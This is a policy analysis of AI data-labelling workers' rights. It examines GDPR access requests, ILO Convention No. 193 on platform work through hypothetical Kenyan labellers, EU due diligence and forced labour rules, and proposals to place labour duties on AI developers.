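The same right of access can help researchers find out what workers have signed. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), moderators in Kenya and Nigeria used the GDPR to ask outsourcing firms for the data held about them. The African Content Moderators Union took part in the study, and five of its members are co-authors. Many of the workers had signed non-disclosure agreements without receiving a copy, so they could not check what they were forbidden to say.

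In four cases, the companies handed over documents, including employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements that they had never given to the workers. These are stronger evidence than a worker's memory of her contract because the employer supplied them. Getting them also doesn't depend on an employer's goodwill, since ignoring an access request can break the law. Fairwork had examined contracts at Sama before, but only because the company cooperated, and a company that dislikes its score can stop cooperating. Sama made 24 policy changes during that process and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, then fell to 3 in the next assessment.

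Four cases are too few to describe an industry, and companies differed in how much they sent, partly because they disagreed about which employment records count as personal data. The method also needs a connection to Europe. The GDPR applies to companies established in the EU, even when the person asking lives elsewhere, and to some companies based elsewhere when they monitor people in the EU. Teleperformance, one of the firms in the study, is French. Outlier's workers in Vienna or Paris live in the EU, but the company is based elsewhere. A labeller in Nairobi working directly for an American platform may have neither connection. Tighanimine and colleagues read the law more broadly and consider it enough that personal data flows into or out of the EU. If regulators accepted this reading, many more African workers could use the method, but the text of the law gives firmer support to claims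 against companies with a European establishment.

### Workers whose cases nobody hears

Lawsuits and complaints can put details on the public record that a company would not have published. Agape's suit describes how Scale AI allegedly counted working time, and noyb's filings list the trackers on a worker's computer. But these details come from people willing to bring a case, and a company can often end the case before a court or regulator tests their claims. If Scale AI settled with a single worker, the agreement could keep the sum and the evidence confidential. Class action settlements are more open because a judge normally has to approve them.

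Arbitration also keeps complaints out of public view. Many American companies require in their contracts that a private arbitrator, rather than a court, hear any dispute. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the US Supreme Court upheld clauses that make employees bring such claims individually. Few people owed $300 would pursue a claim alone, and those who did would usually have it heard in private. The number of public suits against a platform is therefore a poor guide to how many of its workers have complaints.

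Workers abroad have even fewer options. The Fair Labor Standards Act generally doesn't cover work done outside the United States, whoever pays for it. Tighanimine and colleagues write that Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them. Those workers could sue in their own courts, but they would have to pursue a company in San Francisco for what might be a few weeks' earnings.

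People who work through accounts bought on the black market are even harder to reach. A person using someone else's European account can't demand unpaid wages or ask what data the platform holds about her without revealing that the account isn't hers.

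## The 2026 international treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the first binding global treaty on platform work. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193, covers online tasks as well as deliveries and taxi rides. Kenya, India and the Philippines could all join it, whereas the EU's Platform Work Directive applies only within the EU. But the treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and none was known to have done so by early December 2026.

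### Three years of preparation and one long night

Employers' and workers' organisations negotiate ILO treaties alongside governments. Each country can send two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, and all four vote separately. The delegates adopted the Convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Only two governments voted against it, New Zealand and the United States, where many of the largest buyers of annotation are based. *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, an article by MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu for a law firm that represents employers, wrongly describes the eight votes as eight countries. RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives, lists eleven governments that abstained, including Germany, the United Kingdom and India, which is a major seller of annotation.

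The ILO put platform work on its agenda in 2023 and sent out a questionnaire asking whether countries wanted a treaty. BIICL's *2025 International Labour Conference* counts 141 replies from member states and more than 300 from employers' and workers' organisations. The first negotiating committee met in June 2025. It held 26 sittings, according to CICOPA's *Is this a giant leap in the making?* (2025), but the labour law blog OnLabor writes that it settled little beyond definitions and scope. Dawn's *World's first gig work treaty heads towards ILO approval* (2026) reports that a second committee finished the text on 11 June 2026, after nearly two weeks of meetings and a full night of talks.

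The hardest question was which protections should depend on being an employee. The German employers' federation (BDA) had argued in *Position zum Normensetzungsverfahren zur Verhandlung einer ILO-Regelung im Bereich der Plattformökonomie* (2025) that questions of collective bargaining and workplace safety arise only when there is an employment contract. But Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch, in *AI Runs the Global Gig Economy. Governments Must Respond* (2026), wanted a presumption of employment wherever a company acts like an employer, and pay for all working time, which often includes waiting.

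Employers and workers each lost something in the Convention. It extends safety and bargaining rights to self-employed workers, but it contains no presumption of employment. USCIB (2026), an American business association, says negotiators "firmly rejected" that presumption. A USCIB director, Ewa Staworzynska, was the lead negotiator for employers worldwide.

The articles on algorithmic management were also "very heavily contested", according to MacDonald and colleagues, partly because they arguably took the ILO from labour standards into technological ones. This objection is weak for annotation work. On many platforms a program decides who gets work and whose pay to withhold, and labour law could clearly regulate those decisions if a supervisor made them.

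The employers' and workers' spokespersons settled several disputed articles in private, including those on automated decisions and on which country's law applies. In the European Union's closing statement to the conference, *ILC114* (2026), the EU and its members complained that governments had received the deal as a "fait accompli". The ILO had also planned a Recommendation, a non-binding guide to putting the treaty into practice, but Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the negotiators ran out of time. Governments therefore have little official guidance on the Convention's vaguer passages.

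The most detailed interpretation so far is *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, by the law professor Valerio De Stefano (2026). He advised the workers' group during the negotiations and had earlier drafted a convention at the request of the International Trade Union Confederation. He discloses both roles and presents the analysis as his personal view. Where the wording is open, he usually chooses the reading that protects workers more.

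### Online workers and the negotiations

Annotation workers tried to influence the text. On 2 June, the Data Labelers Association, the African Content Moderators Union and several other groups held a press briefing in Nairobi. The Standard (2026) reports that Frida Mwangi, who chairs the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, introduced platform workers as the moderators, labellers and annotators who train AI models. Another speaker asked Kenya's delegation in Geneva to champion this "invisible workforce". Bot Populi's *From Recognition to Responsibility* reports that a solidarity project had held discussions between February and April with 13 data workers and other online workers from eight grassroots organisations.

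The treaty's definitions expressly include online work, and Human Rights Watch names data labelling as an example, but it is unclear how much attention crowdwork got in the committee room. The accounts by USCIB, Human Rights Watch and the EU concentrate on employment status and automated systems, and none mentions a debate about rejected tasks or time spent searching for work. BMZ Digital.Global (2025), a German government site, contrasted delivery riders, who are visible on the street, with online workers, who are "rarely seen" as part of the same workforce.

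HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* (2026) sets out the Kenyan coalition's main demands. The Convention meets few of them in full:

| What the coalition demanded | What the Convention requires |
|---|---|
| Recognition of all platform workers as employees | Correct classification, guided mainly by the facts of the work |
| Full pay for all hours worked | Full and timely payment of whatever is legally due; a minimum wage for employees only |
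| A ban on sign-up fees | No ban |
| Regulated working hours | No rule on hours |
| Extra pay if companies train AI on workers' personal data | Rights to see, correct and delete the data, but no extra pay |
| Dispute resolution in the country where people work | "Easy access" to dispute resolution, with no country specified |

### A labeller in Nairobi and a platform in Singapore

Suppose that Achieng, the Nairobi labeller who scored CVs for a Berlin company, now rates chatbot answers for a developer in San Francisco. She gets the tasks through a Singapore-based crowdwork platform that calls her self-employed. Suppose also that Kenya has ratified the Convention.

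Achieng is clearly a "digital platform worker". Article 1 defines a platform as a company that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at someone's request, online or in a particular place. A site that uses software to assign tasks and score answers fits this definition, though De Stefano would exclude a simple noticeboard for job advertisements. The definition of a worker covers her whatever her employment status. Article 24 obliges Kenya to implement the treaty for people working in its territory, so she is not excluded because the platform is based abroad.

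Kenya could still try to leave her out. Article 2 lets a government exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers where "special problems of a substantial nature" arise. The government would have to consult employers' and workers' organisations, explain the exclusion to the ILO and, where practicable, extend protection later. A government that wanted to keep foreign clients might argue that it cannot inspect platforms with no office in the country. Inspecting them would be a real problem, but a category that included all such platforms would cover so much online work that it could hardly be called limited.

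### Pay depends on status, and status on national law

Article 10 requires platforms to pay workers on time and in full, but only what is "due" to them under the law, a collective agreement or their contract. If the Singapore platform let clients reject answers without paying, as Mechanical Turk did, it could argue that it owed Achieng nothing for her rejected ratings. Article 11 would require the platform to give her clear information about her pay and any deductions, so she might learn exactly how much the rejections had cost her but still not be paid for them.

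The Convention guarantees a minimum wage and compensation for work expenses, such as Achieng's internet connection, only to employees, and the compensation also depends on national law. For other workers, governments must "give consideration" to extending these protections. De Stefano calls this a clear step forward because it brings self-employed workers into wage policy. This requirement could help unions raise the issue with a reluctant ministry, but a government that considered a minimum rate for labellers and decided against it would have met its obligation.

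The Convention also doesn't specify whether searching or waiting for tasks counts as work. If Achieng spent two hours rating answers and a third hour looking for more tasks, Kenyan law would determine whether a minimum wage covered two hours or three. Subasinghe, the legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, proposes in *Making Gig Work Pay* to interpret the pay articles in light of the treaty's stated purpose, the full realisation of decent work. A Kenyan judge who followed him might count the third hour, but a platform's lawyer would point out that Human Rights Watch had asked for a rule counting such time as work and that the final text does not contain one.

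Achieng's best route to a minimum wage is therefore to show that the platform has misclassified her. Article 9 requires governments to ensure correct classification, guided mainly by the facts of how people work and get paid. The platform's control over her rates and access to tasks would point towards employment, but she cannot count on a presumption like the one in the EU directive.

De Stefano thinks the wording still allows countries to adopt such a presumption, which is compatible with USCIB's account. The treaty neither requires nor forbids one. The phrase "among other elements", which Article 9 adds to the facts about work and pay, is more difficult. A platform might want to count the contract's description of Achieng as one of these elements, but De Stefano accepts only elements that help to reveal the real relationship. Novaes (2026), in *From invisibility to protection*, warns that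 Article 9 gives countries considerable room for interpretation, which could again leave workers unprotected because of how a company classifies them.

### When the task itself is harmful

Former Sama workers asked Kenya's parliament in 2023 to recognise harmful content as an occupational hazard. Article 4 of the Convention could support that demand. It requires governments to prevent diseases and injuries connected with platform work, including among the self-employed, and to specify who is responsible for what. The article doesn't mention psychological harm, but its reference to "any other injuries" to workers' health is broad enough to include it.

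Article 5 gives workers the right to leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an "imminent and serious danger" to their life or health. They must tell the platform promptly, and they must not suffer "undue consequences" for leaving. De Stefano's examples include a rider in severe weather and an online worker exposed to harmful content.

The rider can show imminent danger much more easily than a labeller can. A storm can injure him within minutes, whereas she may become ill after reading hundreds of descriptions of abuse over several months. A platform could argue that no single passage put her in imminent danger. She could reply that the next passage might trigger a panic attack, and a court could agree, but the treaty's text does not settle the point.

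Many crowdworkers can already skip a task they dislike, but the software may record the skipped task and then offer them less work. De Stefano argues that the ban on undue consequences covers automated penalties. That reading is sensible, since the right would otherwise be nearly useless on a platform with no human supervisor. For prolonged exposure, Article 4 is probably the better basis for protection, because a government could use it to require counselling or daily limits before anyone is in immediate danger.

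### Explanations, and a review by someone

Before Achieng starts work, the platform must tell her whether automated systems monitor her, evaluate her or make decisions about her work. Article 13 also requires it to explain how far these systems affect her conditions and access to tasks. Unlike the EU directive, the treaty doesn't require the platform to reveal how much weight each factor has in these decisions. Article 14 adds a general duty on governments to ensure "responsible use" of these systems, consistent with fundamental labour rights.

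Article 15 is more useful to an individual worker. If an automated decision seriously harms her working arrangements or access to work, she can ask for a written explanation. She can also ask for a review if such a decision suspends her account or withholds money due to her. If her accuracy score fell from 94% to 81% overnight and most of her tasks disappeared, the platform might have to explain that it had compared her ratings with a new set of reference answers. She could then look for mistakes in the comparison.

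Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in this process. De Stefano and the EU both take this to mean that a person must take part in the review, and De Stefano adds that this person must be able to reverse the decision. A company might prefer to have an employee approve automated reviews in batches, which the treaty does not explicitly rule out. The treaty also allows countries to take employment status into account, which could give contractors a weaker procedure. MacDonald and colleagues think it is hard to know how countries will put these rules into practice.

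Article 15 would not help Achieng if one of the developer's employees read her ratings and rejected them by hand, because no automated system would have generated the decision. If the developer's own script rejected them, there could be the same dispute as under the EU directive about whether a platform is responsible for a client's software.

Her rights over personal data are clearer. Article 16 lets her ask to see, correct or erase the data the platform holds about her, subject to laws on how long companies must keep records. This resembles the right of access that African content moderators have used under the GDPR, but she would not need a connection to Europe to use it.

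### What "preferably" leaves open

The platform's terms might state that Singapore law governs Achieng's contract and that she must bring any dispute in Singapore. Under Article 19, the law of the country where she works should "preferably" govern her terms, unless national law or an international agreement provides otherwise. But the article also refers to taking "the contractual arrangements" into account, and a lawyer for the platform could cite that phrase to defend the Singapore clause.

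De Stefano argues that they cannot be given so much weight, because Article 21 guarantees workers easy access to remedies. If Achieng were owed $60, a right to sue in Singapore would be worthless to her. This is a good reason to let her sue in Nairobi, but it bears less directly on which law a Nairobi court should apply.

His earlier draft for the unions had gone further. Social Europe's *Shaping the Future of Digital Work* describes how the draft made two countries responsible for enforcing the rules, the one where the platform has its legal seat and the one where the worker usually works. Under that model, Singapore's labour authorities would also have had to act. The adopted treaty requires each country to implement the rules for platforms operating and workers working in its territory. A resolution passed with it encourages countries to cooperate, according to the ILO's *How will the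 new convention n°193 promote decent work*.

Kenya could remove much of the doubt by legislating that its own law and courts protect anyone who does platform work in the country, which the Convention allows because it sets only minimum standards. Kenya would still have to collect the money, which would be hard if the company had no office or bank account there. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency, says the treaty prevents platforms from evading it by operating across borders. That is the treaty's aim, but such a company could probably still evade it.

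Article 24, which obliges governments to protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information", could cause further disputes. Staworzynska praised how the treaty balances this protection with workers' rights. De Stefano replies that secrecy cannot become a blanket reason to refuse information that workers or inspectors need. Mexico's government made the same point during the negotiations. Platforms will probably invoke the clause when workers ask how the scoring works, because a detailed answer might also help people cheat.

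The treaty does not require the platform to tell Achieng who ordered her work, so a developer could still conceal its identity with a project name like "Crab Generation". The treaty also does not require platforms to report how many people work through them, although Article 8 encourages the registration of self-employed workers, which might help governments count some of them.

### No specific duties for the client

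The developer in San Francisco may write Achieng's instructions, set the deadline and decide how much to pay the platform, but the Convention gives the developer no specific duties towards her. Article 24 requires governments to divide responsibility between platforms and any intermediaries the platforms use, and leaves out clients such as the developer.

The treaty mentions clients elsewhere. The preamble acknowledges that they may be in a different country from the platform and the worker, and Article 6 requires protection from harassment by clients. Article 4 might also allow governments to place duties on clients, because governments are to specify the safety responsibilities of platforms, workers, public authorities and "other relevant actors". A developer that orders labels for thousands of violent passages seems relevant in the ordinary sense of the word. Kenya could use this article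 to make such developers warn workers about the material or pay for counselling, but the treaty does not oblige it to. Without such a national law, a duty on the developer would have to come from another source, such as AI regulation.

### An employee in an outsourcing firm's office

Otieno labels data for the same developer, but he is an employee of an outsourcing firm and works in its Nairobi office. Whether the Convention covers him depends on how the firm organises his work.

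If the firm had a contract with the Singapore platform and logged its staff in to do the platform's tasks, it would look like an intermediary under Article 1, which includes companies that supply workers through contracts with both the platform and the worker. Otieno would qualify as a platform worker too, because the definition includes people who are "employed". Kenya would have to decide which duties fell on the firm and which on the platform.

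Otieno's position is less certain if the developer runs the labelling website itself and uses it only for its own projects, because the developer would be both the possible platform and the client. Kala, who reached Microsoft's UHRS through an outsourcing company, worked in a similar arrangement. The EU directive's explanatory notes address platforms that are their own clients, but the Convention has no equivalent passage. A court could still find that the developer was organising work through a platform, in which case the developer would owe Otieno a platform's duties.

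The firm might also use its own software to send him tasks. Read literally, Article 1 could then make the firm a platform, since it uses technology to organise paid work at a client's request. To qualify, the software would have to make some decisions automatically, such as assigning tasks by accuracy score. But the same reading could also make a call centre with automated scheduling a digital labour platform, and many governments would resist that. The German employers' federation had wanted a narrow definition from the start. National lawmakers will probably have to decide which firms count as platforms.

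Otieno's basic pay doesn't depend much on the answer, because Kenyan employment law already entitles him to a minimum wage, which Achieng might not have. He has more to gain from the rules on automated decisions. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* finds that some non-EU countries provide few specific safeguards for workers who are subject to similar software but don't work through platforms. If the same program scored Otieno and Achieng, and the treaty did not cover him, only she could use the treaty to demand an explanation for a bad score.

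### Waiting for two ratifications

The Convention will come into force twelve months after the ILO registers the second ratification. For a country that ratifies later, it will take effect twelve months after that country's ratification is registered. In July, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) showed no date of entry into force. In September, union leaders in Mauritius were still asking the labour minister to ratify the treaty, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. Even if two countries registered their ratifications before the end of 2026, the treaty would not bind them until late 2027.

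MacDonald and colleagues expect dozens of countries to ratify, but not the United States. The EU has said it will first analyse which measures would fit national legal systems. American opposition would not prevent Kenya from applying the Convention to people who work in Kenya, but the United States would have no obligation under it to help Kenya pursue an American platform.

Kenya's record gives little reason to expect quick ratification. allAfrica's *Kenya* reports that in 2023 President Ruto promised to ratify two other ILO conventions within three months, a 2011 convention on domestic workers and another on workplace violence and harassment. In May 2025 he was again promising to ratify both, according to *Ruto* (Etyang, 2025). The new treaty could also conflict with his government's efforts to attract outsourcing companies.

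The ILO has no power to enforce its treaties. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that ILO members can submit complaints, which may lead to investigations and put pressure on governments, and that individuals may be able to sue a platform once a country has put the treaty into national law. Kenya's constitution makes ratified treaties part of Kenyan law, so Achieng's lawyer could cite the Convention in court. But most of the Convention's articles require governments to take "measures", and a judge would have little to enforce against the platform until parliament had decided what those measures were.

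## Proposals to put data-labour duties into AI rules

The 2026 treaty on platform work gives developers that order annotation no specific duties towards the people who do it. Most current reform proposals try to create such duties. The modest ones would require developers to publish facts about their annotation workers, while the more demanding ones would require developers to prevent harm, or to pay the workers when a vendor fails to.

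*The Invisible Layer* (Sanjay, Gebrekidan and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the think tanks that advise the G20 governments, calls for a due diligence framework that would hold AI developers accountable for the labour behind their systems. Gebrekidan has worked as a content moderator in Kenya. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) has a longer list of proposals, based on expert interviews and on consultations in Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia. Silva's study for SOMO provides evidence of how much power clients have over vendors. She used public sources such as company statements, so the study shows the effects of the contracts better than their wording. This research identifies problems better than it tests remedies, and none of it measures how a new duty would affect wages.

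### Vendor names and wages in the documentation

GIZ wants the countries where developers are based to require lists of vendors and figures on pay and how much harmful material workers see. Silva similarly asks technology companies to disclose which annotation services they use and under what conditions.

Legislators could add annotation workers' employer, location and pay to the documentation that AI laws already require. The EU's AI Act, for instance, will make the developer of a hiring tool describe how people labelled its data. A new entry might state that 140 employees of a named Nairobi firm scored CVs for six months, at a median of $2.10 an hour including waiting time. A labour inspector who read the entry would know which firm to visit, and so would a union if the entry were public.

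Such a rule would need careful wording, because an average can hide low pay. Suppose a developer uses ten annotators in Kenya at $2 an hour and one American physicist at $50. Their average wage is $6.36, more than three times what the annotators earn. A useful rule would require developers to report the median wage in each country, count unpaid time, and include workers hired through a vendor's subcontractors. It also couldn't follow the Foundation Model Transparency Index in giving developers credit for saying that they don't know.

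In its companion report on working conditions, GIZ also asks governments to ban non-disclosure agreements that stop workers from reporting abuses. A ban would make a pay rule easier to enforce, because a labeller who saw a false figure could legally report it.

Norway already has a law that lets people ask a company about working conditions in its supply chain, and the company must answer within three weeks. But according to GIZ, the company doesn't have to give details such as pay per task or how often clients reject work. A developer could also publish a very low wage and change nothing. The experts GIZ interviewed therefore wanted disclosure to have economic consequences, and GIZ suggests fines, limits on market access and exclusion from public contracts.

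### Due diligence by the developer

A due diligence law requires more than disclosure. If a developer sent violent passages to the Nairobi firm that employs Otieno, the developer would have to find out which vendors and subcontractors handle the text, assess how the work could injure people, and take steps to prevent those injuries.

GIZ recommends that employers grade tasks by exposure to harmful material, cap the daily or weekly time spent on the worst ones, and regularly move people off them. It also recommends that employers pay for independent trauma specialists instead of relying on their own personnel departments, list hazard pay separately on payslips, and give workers 30 days' notice before a long assignment ends.

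A developer's own purchasing can also cause the harm. A vendor that receives $3 for an hour of work can't keep paying workers $4, even if it has signed a code of conduct. Thomson Reuters recommends that buyers audit their own rates, deadlines and payment terms as well as their suppliers.

GIZ doubts that existing supply chain laws suit annotation. Inspectors can visit a garment factory, but evidence of a home-based labeller's working conditions is mostly in task logs, pay rates and rejection records, which these laws don't require companies to disclose. Germany's law also focuses on direct suppliers, so a client may not have to do much about a subcontractor until something serious has happened. According to BMZ's *Invisible Work Online*, German companies also account for only a small share of global demand for online work, although the market is growing, partly because AI needs more labelled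 data.

Few people at GIZ's consultations knew much about due diligence laws, including the EU's. Participants in South Asia were more concerned with getting their own governments to recognise data workers as workers. Due diligence laws usually rely on complaints from the people affected, so they will work poorly if those people have never heard of them.

### What remains of the EU's due diligence directive

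The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024. In 2026, before any company had to comply, the European Union narrowed it considerably:

| | As adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
| Companies from outside the EU | More than €450 million in turnover within the EU | More than €1.5 billion |
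| Start | In stages from July 2027 | 26 July 2029 |
| Regular checks on whether measures work | At least every year | At least every five years |
| Maximum fine | No lower than 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% |
| Compensation claims | EU-wide rules on when a company is liable | National law decides |

Companies will start reporting under the directive from 1 January 2030, according to HSF Kramer's *Omnibus I update*.

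Silva expects the directive to cover the largest technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all sell far more in the EU than the threshold of €1.5 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic may well pass it by 2029. Only EU companies must also have more than 5,000 employees to be covered, so the directive could leave out Mistral, which is French, while covering its American competitors. Most annotation vendors will be too small to be covered, but that matters less if their clients are.

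This directive covers suppliers that help a company develop a service, and the rights it protects include an adequate living income for self-employed workers. GIZ's complaint that supply chain laws focus on goods and overlook the self-employed therefore doesn't fit it very well. The greater problem for annotation workers is that the directive may require developers to find out very little about them.

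The developer begins with a "scoping exercise", in which it identifies the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It uses only reasonably available information, so as a rule it doesn't question its suppliers. It then examines those areas in depth. Even then, it may ask a vendor with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it can't reasonably get that information elsewhere. A developer that takes all the appropriate steps but still misses a problem won't face a penalty.

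Published research could become more important as a result. The directive lets companies use independent reports to identify harm, and after years of articles, lawsuits and worker surveys, a developer could hardly claim to have no information about Nairobi. But companies that rely on such reports might miss a new annotation centre in a town that no journalist had visited.

The directive may also require a developer to suspend its relationship with a vendor, as a last resort, if the vendor can't or won't fix a serious problem. The developer must first consider whether suspension would cause manifestly more harm than the problem itself. If it goes ahead, it must give reasonable notice and try to limit the effects. These rules address the kind of problem seen in Kenya, where workers lost their jobs after bad publicity, but they wouldn't obviously stop a client from leaving for commercial reasons,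 as Google said it did when it ended Appen's contract.

National governments may not make the core steps of due diligence stricter, but they may adopt rules for specific products, services or situations. The Netherlands could probably require due diligence from anyone who buys annotation of violent material. A general due diligence law for the whole AI sector would be riskier, because the explanatory notes rule out national laws on due diligence "in an entire sector".

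### Why a ban on forced-labour products fits labels poorly

From 14 December 2027, the European Union's Forced Labour Regulation will keep products made with forced labour off the EU market. It has no company-size threshold, so it would apply to a start-up as well as to Google. Fairwork writes that workers at outsourcing firms such as Sama and Teleperformance have alleged conditions associated with a risk of forced labour. Forced labour roughly means work that someone has not agreed to and does under threat, so low pay alone would not qualify.

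The ban applies only to products. Slaughter and May's *European Commission publishes guidelines for the Forced Labour Regulation* explains that the Commission's June 2026 guidelines define products widely, to include manufactured goods, crops and minerals, but exclude services. A firm that rates a chatbot's answers for a client is selling a service, even though it delivers a table of ratings. A ready-made dataset that anyone can buy looks more like a product, but it is unlike any of the examples in the guidelines.

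The penalties are also designed for physical goods. Authorities can order a company to withdraw its products and recycle or destroy them, and customs officers can stop them at the border, but a chatbot does not pass through customs. Its developer can delete the ratings, but they have already changed the model during training, along with a huge amount of other data, and their influence can't be reliably removed. An authority would have to consider banning the whole model. That seems unlikely, because under the regulation authorities must set priorities partly by how much of the final product they suspect was made with forced labour.

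The ban is more likely to apply to goods that contain AI. Suppose a carmaker trained an automatic braking system on images in which people working under threat had outlined the pedestrians. The car is certainly a product, and the ban covers forced labour at any stage of production, but the carmaker might argue that labelling is a service. The authority would also have to prove that the labour was forced, which inspecting the car or its software would not reveal.

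### Making clients liable for unpaid wages

GIZ also proposes making the companies at the top of the chain legally responsible for labour conditions at their subcontractors. If a vendor in Nairobi closes its office owing 300 labellers $200 each, the workers currently have to pursue the vendor for the $60,000. With joint liability, they could claim it from the developer, which could then try to recover it from the vendor. EU law has a similar rule for construction workers whose employers post them to another country, who can generally claim unpaid minimum wages from the contractor one step above their employer.

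The main argument for joint liability is that developers already have a great deal of control over their vendors. Silva found that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while large technology companies keep several vendors and can compare their prices. Telus has told investors that losing a major contract is a serious risk and that clients may push for lower prices. A vendor can suddenly lose a large share of its income when one client leaves. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, Google, whose business was reportedly worth $150 million, about a fifth of Scale AI's revenue, announced it would leave. A month after Meta's deal, Scale AI said it would cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. Scale AI told Silva there was no evidence that Meta's investment had affected its annotation workers' earnings or opportunities, and the timing alone doesn't prove that it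 did.

Joint liability could also change what clients require of their vendors. A client that sets rules on pay and hours risks being treated by a court as the workers' employer, so its lawyers may advise against setting them. If the law made the client liable for unpaid wages either way, avoiding such rules would no longer protect it from that liability.

If a labeller worked for five developers in a week, the platform's task records could show how much each developer owed in wages. It would be much harder to divide responsibility for a psychological illness that developed over three years of reading disturbing text for a dozen clients. Legislators could start with rules on wages, or have clients pay into a common fund for injuries.

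Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association would prefer to remove the vendor. She told Tech Policy Press, in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, that if she worked directly for Meta, she would be well paid and protected from harm. None of the three main proposals would require developers to hire their annotators directly.

### Governments as customers

Governments buy a lot of AI and can choose the terms. GIZ recommends adding labour clauses to their contracts for AI services, covering a living wage, disclosure of subcontractors and a right to independent audits. Silva also wants governments to use their purchasing power. These clauses wouldn't require a new AI law, and a city or ministry could try them on one contract.

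Data-labour duties in government contracts would work best where the government orders the annotation itself. A health ministry that wanted 50,000 X-rays labelled could set a minimum rate and visit the vendor. If it bought a subscription to an existing chatbot, it would be a small customer asking about annotation finished months earlier, and the developer might give up the sale rather than accept the duties.

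Governments can also be as secretive as companies. Dias describes a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation that found that Appen supplied a secret US military unit called Big Safari and that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly contributed. A military client would probably ask for an exemption from any rule that made it name its vendors.

GIZ recommends pilot projects and does not report results from any, so procurement is a cheap option with little evidence behind it so far.

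### Ratings and guidelines

Developers and vendors can also adopt voluntary standards, and some have. Fairwork rates annotation companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Its *Tinkogroup Final Report* (2026) assesses an Estonian company whose annotators work remotely, mostly from Ukraine. The researchers used documents, evidence from managers, a worker survey and interviews. Tinkogroup made 15 changes to its policies and employment terms during the evaluation, which suggests that a company that already wants to improve can do so quickly with outside help.

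The industry as a whole looks worse. In its 2025 ratings, Fairwork found that only four of 16 online work platforms ensured the local minimum wage, according to Allwork.Space's *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy* (2025). Fairwork awards points only where it finds evidence, so some of the other 12 may have paid the minimum wage too. Jonas Valente, who co-leads the ratings, said in HRreview's *Online gig economy exposes global labour protection failures, Oxford study finds* that voluntary improvements "will never be enough". His opinion carries some weight because Fairwork is itself one of the best-known voluntary schemes.

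The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include large AI companies, wrote guidance for the clients instead. It published a paper on responsible sourcing in 2021 and then worked with Google's DeepMind on a short set of guidelines. They ask developers to:

- pay at least the local living wage;
- run a pilot before launching a task;
- choose workers who suit the task;
- give them tested instructions;
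- keep a channel open for their questions.

The pilot matters for pay because it shows how long a task takes. If a developer assumes that a task takes two minutes and pays 20 cents for it, the wage looks like $6 an hour. If a pilot shows that people need five minutes, the developer learns that it is offering $2.40 an hour.

Outsiders can't easily find out who follows such guidance. Google has guidelines on the ethical sourcing of data work, and Microsoft has assessed its AI supply chain and identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks. Silva says the companies reveal so little about their vendors that it is nearly impossible to judge how effective these commitments are.

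General certificates for ethical business can also hide poor treatment of workers. GIZ points out that a company could become a certified B Corp with 80 of 200 points overall, so good environmental practices could make up for poor labour practices. The organisation behind the certificate has announced minimum requirements in each area, starting in 2026.

### Why use AI rules for this?

A labour ministry can regulate the vendors in its own country. Kenya can make Sama pay a minimum wage, but it has little power to make a developer in San Francisco pay Sama enough to cover a higher wage. AI laws often apply to whoever sells a system in a given market, wherever they built it. The AI Act already requires foreign developers to describe labels that people made in Nairobi, and it could also require developers to report what those people earned.

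This is the best argument for putting at least some duties into AI rules. It supports disclosure duties better than wage duties, because a European regulator can demand a document far more easily than it can decide what a fair wage is in Nairobi or Manila.

Supporters such as GIZ also consider accounts of responsible AI incomplete if they leave out annotation workers. A developer could honestly report that its chatbot shows little bias even though it underpaid the workers whose ratings reduced that bias. But this argument mainly concerns honest advertising, and a company could address it by making narrower claims.

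### Does better treatment produce better labels?

Many reformers argue that developers would benefit from treating annotation workers well because tired, underpaid people make mistakes. If that were reliably true, AI rules on data quality would already protect the workers to some extent, and new duties would cost less than they seem to.

Dias describes Brazilians working for Meta through Appen who classified posts, including some about politics and severe floods, for around ten cents each. They had to classify 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, and received $3.50 for each hour they completed successfully. Under pressure and without adequate guidelines, many asked ChatGPT for the answers, so Meta may have received a chatbot's guesses while believing they were human judgements.

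In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) describe an experiment in which they paid Mechanical Turk workers different amounts to put traffic camera pictures in chronological order. Better-paid workers sorted more sets of pictures, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate didn't feel more generous to them.

Later studies found exceptions. Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015) found that pay affected the quality of questionnaire answers from workers in India but not from those in the United States. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) offered bonuses for good work, which improved quality only in tasks where extra effort could help, such as proofreading.

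These experiments lasted minutes or hours and mostly varied pay per task, so they can't show what happens when a labeller works ten-hour days for a year, fears losing her account or reads about violence all day. Time limits may also matter more than pay. The Brazilian workers might have done better with three minutes per post at the same hourly wage, and might have kept using ChatGPT at twice the wage if they still had only 90 seconds for each.

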